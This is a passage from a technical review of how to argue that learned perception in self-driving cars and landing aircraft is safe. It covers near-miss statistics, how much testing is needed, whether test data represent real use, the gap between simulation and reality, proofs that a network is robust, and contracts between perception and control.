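Here σ is a scale and ξ describes how slowly the tail declines. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−z/σ).

In an invented example, a car approaches 10,000 stopped vehicles and is meant to stop 4 metres short of each. It never hits one, but in 100 approaches it stops less than 2 metres away. The excess is 2 metres minus the gap left, so a collision is an excess of 2 metres. Suppose the data give a scale of 0.3 metres.

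| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Collisions per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.000017 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.0013 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 0.0060 | 60 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, and the estimates in the table differ by a factor of more than 300. The gain over the 3/p rule, which would support a rate no lower than 300 collisions per million from these data, is therefore less certain than it seems. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 near misses, and so about a million approaches.

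The method also assumes that collisions are more severe cases of whatever causes the near misses. This is plausible for worn brakes or a detector that reports vehicles a little late. But if a detector does not recognise an overturned lorry, the car fails to brake at all, and no near misses warn of the collision. Extreme value theory can't predict such a collision from the other 9,999 approaches.

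Near misses are also hard to interpret. Disengagements are the most widely reported kind, but Zhao and colleagues argue against using them to measure safety. Some drivers take over unnecessarily, while others fail to notice a danger and avoid a crash only by luck. Drivers may also become less alert as the car improves.

For a perception component, engineers could apply the method to the longest gap in detection during each approach. In Salay and colleagues' example, a gap of 14 frames is hazardous, so gaps of 8 to 13 frames would be near misses. A useful study would fit the distribution to the shorter gaps in a large set of recordings and check whether it predicts the number of longer gaps, doing both separately for ordinary and unusual vehicles.

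### Rates within reach

| Claim | Evidence needed without a failure, at 95% confidence | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 1,000 encounters | 3,000 encounters | Feasible for a single test programme |
| 8 misses in a million encounters | 375,000 encounters | Feasible only with a very large fleet or a large archive of recordings |
| One collision in 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km | Feasible for a fleet, but the claim is about the whole car |
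| 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | Feasible only after wide deployment |
| 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 30 million hours | Out of reach before release |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | Out of reach |

Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, so one company has long been able to drive the mileage in the third row, though not with a single version of the software. Testing alone will not support the failure rates in the last two rows for any component that runs continuously.

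The second row, the detector's leaf claim, is on the border of what testing can support. If a car meets a stopped vehicle once in 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars that drive eight hours a day meets 80 a day and needs almost 13 years to support the claim. If the company retrains the network every three months, each version meets only about 7,200 stopped vehicles. That supports a rate of about 420 misses per million, roughly fifty times the limit.

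Here a perception component has an advantage over a whole car, because engineers can replay old recordings through a new network. What the camera recorded does not depend on which network later processes it, so test encounters add up from version to version, as long as nobody trains on them. But a team that tests every version on the same archive of recordings and keeps the one with the fewest misses is gradually fitting its network to the archive, and the 3/p rule then gives too favourable an answer. To rely on such an archive, engineers would need a bound on this bias that is still useful at failure rates of a few per million.

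## Whether the test data represent the conditions of use

The 3/p rule assumes that every test encounter is a random draw from the encounters the car will have in service. An archive of 375,000 recordings from one motorway in July would not meet this assumption. The safety case therefore needs a side claim that the test data resemble the conditions of use. People who write such claims often treat four different properties as one.

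*Volume* is the amount of data. *Relevance* means that everything in the data could occur in the operating domain. *Coverage* means the data include every condition that matters, and *representativeness* means each condition is as common in the data as in use. A dataset can have some of these properties and lack others.

| Data for the motorway detector | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A million encounters on one motorway in July | Volume, relevance | Coverage, representativeness |
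| One image of every combination on a list of conditions | Coverage of the list | Representativeness, since rare combinations count as much as common ones |
| 10,000 encounters drawn at random from a fleet's driving | Relevance, representativeness | Coverage of rare conditions |
| A large collection that includes snow and city streets | Volume | Relevance |

Coverage and representativeness often conflict. If one stopped vehicle in 100,000 is a lorry lying on its side, a random sample of 10,000 encounters with stopped vehicles has about a 10% chance of containing one. A team that adds such lorries to its data improves coverage but makes them far more common in the data than on the road.

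### Describing the operating domain

Checking whether test data cover the conditions of use requires a list of those conditions. The international standard ISO 34503 divides the description of an operating domain into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car itself). ASAM OpenODD, from a car industry standards body, is a machine-readable format for such descriptions, so a program can use them, for example, to check whether a recording is relevant.

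The specified operating domain may differ from the place where the car will drive. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) therefore proposes a second description, the "target operating domain", which names the actual routes or area. This matters for representativeness because an abstract domain such as "dry motorways by day" has no operational profile, since traffic can be counted only on particular roads.

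Even a short list of attributes produces more combinations than any dataset can contain. Twenty attributes with four levels each make 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, so a million images could include at most one in a million of them. Engineers often settle for combinatorial coverage, which requires only that every combination of two (or three) levels from different attributes appear at least once. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 3,040. Each image contains 190 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen images can include them all.

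This is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two conditions, such as a failure to detect white vehicles in low sun. It can overlook a fault that requires three, and it provides very little information about miss rates. One image without a miss rules out only miss rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. A camera may also be sensitive to something that nobody listed, such as a lorry the same colour as the sky.

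### When the proportions are wrong

Suppose that condition j makes up a share tⱼ of the test data and a share rⱼ of encounters on the road, and that the detector's error rate in it is eⱼ. Then

error in the test = Σⱼ tⱼeⱼ and error on the road = Σⱼ rⱼeⱼ

If engineers know both sets of shares, they can correct the result by weighting each test image by rⱼ/tⱼ. In the earlier example of a detector that is worse at night, this changes the 3% from a test split evenly between day and night to 1.4% for a car that does a tenth of its driving at night.

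Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. As a rule of thumb, n reweighted encounters give about the same precision as n / Σⱼ(rⱼ²/tⱼ) unweighted encounters sampled from use, where rⱼ and tⱼ are the shares of condition j in use and in the test. If it rains in 20% of encounters on the road but in only 1% of 10,000 test encounters, the sum is 4.65 and the test is about as precise as 2,150 encounters sampled on the road, because only 100 of the test encounters were in rain.

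Engineers can still bound the error on the road when they are uncertain how common each condition is there. If no condition is more than k times as common on the road as in the test, the error on the road is at most k times the test error. In the example, k is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the error is at most 5.4%. Another bound uses the distance between the two profiles, d = ½ Σⱼ|rⱼ − tⱼ|. The error on the road is at most the test error plus d, which in the example is 3% + 40% = 43%. The ratio bound is much more useful for rare failures. With a k of 2, a detector with four misses per million in the test would just satisfy the motorway claim. For the distance bound to support the same claim, d would have to be below eight in a million, and checking that would take an enormous sample.

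All of these results assume that the error rate within a condition is the same in the test as on the road. The assumption fails if "rain" means drizzle in the test data and downpours on the road. Engineers can split rain into finer conditions, but then they have fewer images of each.

A condition that is absent from the test has tⱼ = 0, so calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and no finite k exists. Its error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. If absent conditions make up a share a of encounters, the overall error rate is uncertain by a. Even if the motorway detector made no errors in all the other conditions, we could be certain that it met its limit only if absent conditions made up fewer than eight encounters in a million.

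Engineers can estimate a, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind, with a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. If 100,000 random encounters include 40 kinds seen once, the chance is about 400 in a million, fifty times the detector's limit. The estimate depends on a judgment about what counts as a kind.

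### Causal models of the operating domain

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, University of York, 2026) proposes a kind of model that might do for perception part of what physics does for a pressure transmitter. It builds on structural causal models, in which an equation calculates each variable from its direct causes and a random term. A structural causal world model combines such equations with logical rules and probabilities, in a form that people can read and a program can check. It describes the conditions in the surroundings and in the system under which the system can operate safely. The paper illustrates the method by analysing hazards and deriving safety requirements for automated driving.

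Causes are included because correlations in test data can mislead. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that a model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but an assessor needs to know what happens when visibility itself gets worse. In the following invented example, a company recorded rain mostly in towns, where stopped vehicles are near, and dry weather mostly on motorways, where they are far.

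| | Misses, near vehicles | Misses, far vehicles | Share of far vehicles | Misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1% | 10% | 90% | 9.1% |
| Rain | 2% | 20% | 10% | 3.8% |

Rain doubles the miss rate at either distance, yet the overall miss rate is less than half as high with rain as without it. With a causal model that includes the effect of road type on distance, the engineers would see that they must compare miss rates at the same distance, and that they should expect a miss rate of 20% for far vehicles on a wet motorway.

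Such a model could also reduce the number of combinations to test. If only five of the twenty attributes directly affect whether the detector misses a vehicle, engineers need to cover 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations instead of a trillion, and to know how often each of those 1,024 occurs on the new roads. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, expect causal models to allow more rigorous statements about whether safety requirements are complete and consistent.

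But the claim that only five attributes matter becomes a leaf claim that needs its own evidence. A cause nobody thought of will be missing from the model, just as it would be from a list. A convincing test would be to build a model from data on one region, use it to predict a detector's miss rate in another, and then measure that rate.

### SMIRK's data and results

SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake by Borg and colleagues, avoids many of these difficulties because its operating domain is very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road between green fields, in clear daylight and without other traffic. It meets at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

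The data specification requires the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For instance, the images must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle at which a camera can see an upright person. To meet these requirements, Borg and colleagues took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and had each walk or run 616 routes past a stationary car. They added 100 scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car must not brake.

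The test data cover the listed conditions extremely well. Whether they are representative is less clear, because that depends on which population they are meant to reflect. Men make up 50% of the pedestrian figures, compared with 39% of the Swedish population, 31% of pedestrians in accidents and 57% of those in fatal accidents. Borg and colleagues aimed for a mix close to that in fatal accidents, then raised the share of women for fairness. That choice is defensible, but the resulting miss rate is not the share of pedestrians a car would miss on the road.

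The developers trained the network on three adult figures and kept other figures for testing. Engineers who had not developed the network ran the final test, using a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. They also examined subsets of the data separately, such as running pedestrians, children and people at the edge of the picture.

| | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with anomaly check |
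|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres, per image | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres, per image | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so SMIRK needs the anomaly check, which rejects objects that look unlike the training images. But the check also made misses within 50 metres almost 18 times as common. More than nine in ten of the extra misses were of the construction worker. The detector alone missed him in 54 of about 67,600 images, while the detector and check together missed him in 2,600. Presumably the check rejected him because he looked too unlike the three adults in the training data. SMIRK keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so one such error could prevent it from braking.

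The slices also show that the full system missed 22% of pedestrians who touched the edge of the picture, as someone stepping out close to the car would. Such images make up only 0.5% of the test data because of the routes in the scripts. If all these pedestrians were within 50 metres, as the published counts suggest, reweighting shows that the system would meet the 7% limit until they made up about a fifth of pedestrian images in that range. Including this calculation would strengthen the safety case, because an assessor could compare that share with observations of real pedestrians.

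For tests of the whole car, Borg and colleagues listed attributes with 2,430 combinations and used a program to choose 25 scenarios that were meant to include every pair of attribute values. But 25 scenarios are too few, because six figures and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. The published scenarios include 21 of these pairs. The nine missing pairs all involve someone facing directly towards the car or away from it, including a child coming towards it. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car.

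One leaf claim in the safety case is that the test platform is representative of the operational platform. The document cited as evidence describes the slices and the metrics but doesn't compare the simulated camera with a real one. SMIRK doesn't need that comparison because it operates only in the simulator, but in a real car the claim would have no support. The radar raises the same problem, because every pedestrian in the simulator has the same radar signature and every other object has the signature of a simple sphere. The more recent *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) argues for the safety of SimLingo, a driving network that accepts instructions in words, and similarly states as context that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator.

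### How far simulated images differ from real ones

Simulators simplify the sensor as well as the scene. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) explains that CARLA, for example, computes lidar measurements by tracing rays from the sensor to the surfaces around it, while real sensors also have noise from heat, rounding and interference. Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) considered perception particularly difficult to test in simulation. A simulator that is adequate for testing a car's path planning may be unsuitable for testing its perception.

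Generative simulators use a trained network to make simulated scenes look like camera recordings. One way to measure the improvement is to train detectors on the output and test them on real photographs. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), a detector trained on images from the CARLA simulator had an average precision of 16.7 out of 100 on real images, and one trained on the network's versions of those images had 19.4. For segmentation, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 32.4 to 40.8. Compared with the original CARLA images, a simpler version of the network, guided only by the distance to each surface, improved segmentation to 37.4 but reduced detection to 14.7. How realistic a simulator is therefore depends on the task.

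These figures measure how useful the images are for training. For testing, it is more informative to compare how a network trained on real images performs on real and simulated views. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this with views reconstructed from recordings. Between two sets of synthetic views, the perception score changed little while the planning score fell more, so the study attributed most of the fall to the planner. It concluded that the images were good enough to approximate tests of planning. But the perception network's overlap score was only 46.0 even on real views, and such an average would hardly change if the simulator did not reproduce a failure that occurs once in 100,000 encounters.

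*Cam2Sim* (2026) compared behaviour as well. It rebuilt a real city drive inside CARLA, and a camera-based driving network behaved more like it had on the real drive in this reconstruction than in the ordinary simulator. The result is encouraging, although it covers only one urban scenario. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which found persistent differences between simulated, mixed and real tests, warns that generative methods still produce artefacts and hallucinations. In a perception test, these can be worse than crude graphics. For example, if the generator paints over a distant pedestrian, the simulator's ground truth still includes a person whom no detector could find.

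Few studies follow such differences through to their consequences. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) examined 235 studies and sorted their measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one family, and three used all four. Even those three did not necessarily show that a difference in the images changed the driving, or that the change in driving changed a test result.

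### What a claim of simulator fidelity would need

A testable claim would name the network, the class of scenarios and the criterion for passing, for example that the detector reports a stopped vehicle on a dry motorway by the time it is 100 metres away. Engineers would then run each scenario both physically and in simulation, using physical measurements that were not used to build the simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of passes and failures, which in this invented example would cover 1,000 pairs of runs.

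| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 960 | 8 |
| Fails in simulation | 22 | 10 |

The simulator missed 8 of the 18 real failures, although it agreed with reality in 97% of pairs and its higher total of 32 failures makes it seem cautious. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these misses false confidence and distinguish them from the 22 false alarms, which waste time but do not hide a danger.

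False confidence limits how much a simulator can contribute to a claim about rates, because

P(fails in reality) ≤ P(fails in simulation) + P(passes in simulation but fails in reality)

For the motorway detector, the last term has to be below eight in a million. By the 3/p rule, showing this from paired runs alone would take at least 375,000 physical encounters with no cases of false confidence. The engineers wanted to use a simulator to avoid these physical encounters.

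Simulation can still make real tests more informative. Sim2Val, a method that Lambertenghi and colleagues describe, uses paired simulated and real runs to correct an estimate of real performance. With unlimited simulated runs, the variance of such an estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.9, engineers would need about a fifth as many real runs for the same precision. Reducing the number to a hundredth would require a correlation of about 0.995, which is very hard to achieve when the results are rare failures.

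For perception, researchers still need to stage a large number of approaches to many kinds of stopped vehicle on a track, record each one, and rebuild it independently in a simulator. They could then check whether a network misses the vehicle in the same frames of the recording and the simulation, and whether its misses last equally long in both.

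## Robustness and what can be proved about a network

Unlike a test, which covers only the images used in it, a mathematical proof can cover a whole region of possible images. Researchers usually try to prove *local robustness*, which means that a network's output stays the same for every input within a small distance ε of a given image. Some of the most concrete attempts concern networks that detect the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft.

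### Local robustness

Pixel values in a network's input usually run from 0 to 1. A network f is locally robust at an image x₀ if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

All pixels may change at the same time, each by up to ε, in whichever directions are worst for the network. A common choice for ε is 1/255, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. A detector's box can shift slightly without harm, so researchers often require only that it keep overlapping the true box by at least a set amount.

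Local robustness is different from accuracy, generalisation (doing about as well on new images as on the training images) and reliability in use. A network that reports a runway in every image is perfectly robust but useless. An accurate network can also lack robustness. *LipSSD* (2026) tested a standard detector on LARD, a collection of runway images taken mostly from flight simulators. The detector scored 95.1 on unaltered images, but between 1.6 and 16.0 under four attacks (programs that search for small image changes that cause a network to make errors).

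### How bound propagation works

Suppose an image has only two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. A tiny network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.7

and reports a runway if y is positive. Interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step. It gives 0.8 to 1.2 for h₁, 0 to 0.4 for h₂, and therefore 0.1 to 0.9 for y. Since y can't fall to zero, the network reports a runway for every permitted image.

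If the last line subtracts 0.9 instead of 0.7, the interval for y becomes −0.1 to 0.7 and the proof fails, even though the network is still robust. Neither sum inside the brackets can be negative here, so y equals 2x₁ − 0.9, which is at least 0.1. The interval for y is too wide because the method combines the minimum of h₁ with the minimum of h₂, and no image has both. The first occurs only when x₂ is 0.3, and the second only when x₂ is 0.5.

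This error grows with depth. Suppose a network repeats the sum-and-difference layer, with constants added to keep every value positive. The intervals double in width with each layer, while the true range doubles only every two layers. After ten layers, the intervals are 32 times as wide as the true range.

Better methods, such as CROWN, express the bounds as linear formulas in the pixels, which would give the exact answer in this example. In real networks, many of the values inside max(0, ·) can be either positive or negative. For each of these values, CROWN encloses the bent graph of max(0, ·) between straight lines, which adds some error. A tool can remove the error by treating the positive and negative cases separately, but k such splits can produce 2ᵏ cases.

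*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of method can matter when proving that a small runway detector is stable. The tests used 40 simulated views of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away, and required the detector's box to overlap the true one by at least half. Propagating plain intervals through the network did not prove this for any image. CROWN, combined with an exact calculation of the worst overlap, proved it for 97% of images at ε = 0.0004, 75% at 0.0006 and 28% at 0.0008. The detector may also be stable on the remaining images, since CROWN can fail to prove a true property.

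On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a change of 0.0004 is a tenth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The proofs held for larger changes when all pixels had to brighten by the same amount, covering 67% of images at a change of 0.008, or two steps. The detector was least stable when the aircraft was far away. In one distant view, brightening the image by half a step reduced the guaranteed overlap to 0.34.

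### What the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or disprove, and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its makers wrote with an AI coding agent in two months, came second with 3,108.

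The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (13,000 parameters) | Wide ranges of its five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier (138 million) | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified YOLO detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | Bounded changes to the pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
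| Two small vision transformers (about 70,000 each) | One brightness step per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million) | 1 to 15 brightness steps per pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor object classifiers (0.5 to 7.4 million) | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |

VGG-16 shows that size alone does not prevent a proof, and the type of network also matters. Vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another, contain operations that are hard to bound with straight lines. The two vision transformers in the competition have roughly a thousandth as many parameters as a standard one and classify only about 60% of images correctly. For the YOLO detector, the tools had to prove that at least one box still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. The traffic-sign classifiers label up to 96% of German signs correctly, but no tool proved any of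 their 45 properties.

These results do not show what share of ordinary images a tool could certify, because the people who propose the problems choose the images and the size of the changes, and some remove cases that are too easy. A set of networks trained to be provable gives a better idea, because α,β-CROWN tried to certify all 10,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one such network was right on 83.5% of images and provably right on 66.0% for any change of up to two brightness steps. Another, trained for changes of up to eight steps, was right on 57.2% and provably right on 35.5%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are right on more than 90%. Training a network to be provable therefore makes it less accurate, and a less accurate detector may be more dangerous.

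A safety case must also justify trusting the tool. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, but that result is hard to check because the proposers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs, which a separate program could check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than the tool.

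### From robust test images to a safe landing

Even a flawless proof is several steps away from a claim about landings. The full argument would be:

1. At each test image, the detector's output stays the same for all changes up to ε.
2. At each test image, this output is correct.
3. No change up to ε alters the correct answer.
4. Every image the camera takes in service lies within ε of a test image.
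5. If the detector finds the runway in every image, the aircraft lands safely.

A tool can establish that a detector is robust to small changes in the test images, but the detector's output may still be wrong. A detector that fails to recognise a snow-covered runway may also fail on every slightly changed version of the image. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem for their test images by comparing the detector's box with the true one instead of with its output on the unchanged image. Their check therefore depends on accurate labels, which are exact in a simulator but not in photographs.

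The requirement that the correct answer stay the same limits how large ε can be. Fog, for example, mixes light from the scene with grey. If 80% of the scene's light gets through and the fog has a brightness of 0.7, a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. Covering this change requires an ε of 0.12, or about 31 brightness steps. But with that ε, a runway of brightness 0.4 and grass of brightness 0.5 could both become 0.45, and the runway would vanish. A good detector should then change its answer, so engineers cannot cover fog simply by proving robustness for a larger ε. Glare would require an even larger ε, since it can turn a black pixel white.

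With a small ε, nearly every new image is too far from the test images for the proofs to cover it. If each colour value in an image of 256 by 256 pixels can change by at most one step, a proof covers up to 3¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ different 8-bit images, far more than anyone could test, but almost all of them are noisy copies of the same view. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second moves 2.3 metres between frames at 30 frames a second, which shifts the edges of the runway in the image and can change pixels there by dozens of steps. Proofs for two successive frames may therefore not cover any of the views between them.

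Showing that a landing is safe requires evidence about the whole aircraft as well as a correct detector. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that even verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the system's requirements. Cohen and colleagues leave open at what distance the detector should be stable and how much overlap is enough. Answering either question requires knowing how the aircraft uses the bounding box.

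### Proofs about camera movement

One response is to replace pixel distance with a physically meaningful change, such as uniform brightening, called a semantic perturbation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to camera movements.

If the camera turns by a small angle, geometry determines which point of the original image each pixel of the new image shows, so the brightness of each pixel is a function of the angle. Durand and colleagues enclose this function between straight-line segments, using a limit on how fast it can change to ensure that it never crosses them. A verification tool then checks the network for every angle in a given range. For changes of position, the method assumes that the scene is flat and that nothing blocks the view, which fits a runway better than the hangars beside it.

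Durand and colleagues applied the method to a network that reports whether the runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16% of test images for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of up to one degree. Nobody had trained this network to be robust, so a better one may be possible. For traffic-sign networks from the competition, they certified no images for rotations of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to a metre, although 178 of these checks ran out of time. The indoor classifiers in the table did much better, but they were tested on movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

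With this kind of proof, engineers could in principle cover all the views between test images. Only six numbers are needed to describe a camera's position and orientation, and *LARD 2.0* (2026) already describes a landing system's operating domain partly as a cone of approach positions. For example, engineers might want to cover the range of distances in the Reykjavík images, about 1,390 metres, in a corridor 20 metres wide and 10 metres high, with a range of 10 degrees for each of three angles.

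| Size of each cell | Number of proofs | Time at one second per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres and 1 degree | 280 billion | 8,800 years |
| 1 metre and 5 degrees | 2.2 million | 26 days |

One computer can check the larger cells but not the smaller ones. Engineers would need a network that is robust to movements of a metre and 5 degrees, and a tool that can vary all six numbers at once. Durand and colleagues varied one at a time. The result would still apply only to one runway in one kind of light.

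Another way to cover many views is to model image formation with a generator, a trained network that produces images. One set of competition problems joins a generator of road scenes to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The generator's inputs are the true distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, so a proof has to cover only five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of these 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to an overturned lorry if the generator never produces one. To rely on the proof, engineers must also show that the generator represents the scenes the system will encounter, which is as hard as showing that a simulator is realistic.

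### Asking how many nearby images fail

Dong and colleagues question whether engineers need proof that no nearby image fails, since people accept some risk in every practical application. *Probabilistic robustness* is the share of nearby images that keep the correct output, under a stated distribution of changes. Engineers can estimate it by sampling, without new recordings or labels, as long as the changes are too small to alter the right answer. If a network makes no errors on three million random variations of an image, the 3/p rule supports a failure share below one in a million. Their reliability estimate also uses this kind of evidence for each cell.

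But the answer depends on the assumed distribution. Random noise in each pixel rarely resembles drizzle on a lens, so a detector could pass millions of trials with such noise and still fail in the rain. Engineers would need to measure how a real camera's images vary from moment to moment in each kind of weather.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies conformal prediction to runway detection. This statistical method uses labelled images to calculate how much to enlarge the detector's boxes so that they contain the runway with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds on average over new images drawn in the same way as the labelled ones. It therefore requires no measure of pixel distance, but it depends on representative data.

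### Claims that a proof can close

Aviation regulators are interested in such methods. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report in 2023 on formal methods for learned components. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA and its American counterpart ask in their initial guidance for evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire operating domain, including rare cases. Robustness proofs around individual test images cover only small parts of that domain.

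Proofs can come much closer to supporting a safety claim when a network has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu properties cover ranges of aircraft positions and speeds, and several tools now settle all 186 of them with a limit of about two minutes each. Years ago, some took days or never finished. Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. One property of these networks to be checked is that the estimate stays within an expected range when the readings do. Several tools settled all 62 problems in this set. For such networks, a proof can close a leaf claim of the form "for all inputs in this range, the output satisfies this condition", provided the tool is sound and the installed network computes the same results as the one in the proof.

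A proof can establish that noise up to ε will not make a runway detector fail on any image in a given list. This is useful if engineers know how noisy the camera is and the list includes views that matter, such as those at the height where the pilot must decide whether to land. The proof does not establish that the detector misses the runway in at most a few approaches per million, or how it performs in fog. It is relevant to those claims because it rules out one cause of failure on some images, and engineers can use a counterexample to decide where to collect more data.

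Proofs might also help when engineers change a network. The competition's new problem format can describe properties of two networks at once, such as the original detector and the version that runs on the aircraft, whose weights are stored in fewer bits. A proof that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than a harmless amount would let engineers keep their old test results. The original network would serve as the specification, so they would not need to define a runway. But the proof would have to cover every image in the operating domain, and no tool can yet do that for a detector of useful size.

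## Contracts between perception and control

Nobody can yet prove that a detector is right throughout its operating domain. Engineers can instead ask how wrong it may be before the car or aircraft is in danger. A *perception contract* is a claim that, in given states and conditions, the error of an estimate stays within a stated bound with at least a stated probability. If x is the true state (such as a distance, or a position and heading), x̂ is the estimate and b(x) is the permitted error, the contract is

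P(|x̂ − x| ≤ b(x)) ≥ 1 − q

for every state x in a given range, under given conditions. Salay and colleagues' limit of 14 misses was a simple contract.

Contracts are useful because of *assume-guarantee reasoning*, an established method for proving properties of large systems one part at a time. It has two premises:

1. If perception meets the contract, the controller and the vehicle together stay safe.
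2. The camera and the network meet the contract.

It follows that the whole system is safe. This step is deductive, as Rushby's rule requires. Engineers can often prove the first premise because they know the controller's program and the physics of the vehicle. The second premise becomes the leaf claim, which is much more precise than "the network perceives correctly".

### A braking example

The car in the motorway example needs 92.1 metres to stop from 100 km/h, including the one-second delay. Perception reports the distance ten times a second, and the car moves 2.8 metres between reports. The contract requires each report to be within 10% of the true distance. A missed vehicle counts as a report of infinite distance, so it breaks the contract.

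The controller starts braking at the first report of 105 metres or less and keeps braking. Once the true distance falls to 95.4 metres, the contract guarantees that every report is below 105 metres. The car travels at most 2.8 metres before the next report, so it starts braking at least 92.6 metres away and stops in time. This proof covers any sensor that meets the contract, whether it is a radar or a network with a hundred million weights. The contract also prevents very early braking, since a report of 105 metres means that the vehicle is at most 117 metres away.

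This controller may depend on a single report. If one report in 1,000 breaks the contract, the chance of a collision could be as high as one in 1,000, which is 125 times the limit of eight in a million. Raising the threshold to 117 metres gives the car at least five reports to react to, and one that meets the contract is enough. All five would break it about once in 10¹⁵ encounters if errors were independent, but the chance could still be one in 1,000 if errors persist from frame to frame. The contract should therefore cover whole encounters, and allow all five reports to be more than 10% too high in at most eight encounters in a million.

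This is a better leaf claim than one about recall because it covers a narrow range of distances, the tolerance has a reason, and a surveying laser can measure the ground truth. But supporting it still takes 375,000 representative encounters without a failure. A contract gives engineers a precise property and a way to measure it, but does not make it easier to collect enough representative encounters.

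Real vehicles move in more complicated ways, so engineers need software to prove the first premise. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a controller against the worst possible sequence of perception errors and outside disturbances over a fixed period. A controller can also use the contract while it drives. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) finds all the true states that the contract allows for an observation and acts on the riskiest one. In the example, a report of 117 metres could mean a true distance anywhere from 106 to 130 metres, so the controller would assume 106.

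### The weakest assumption

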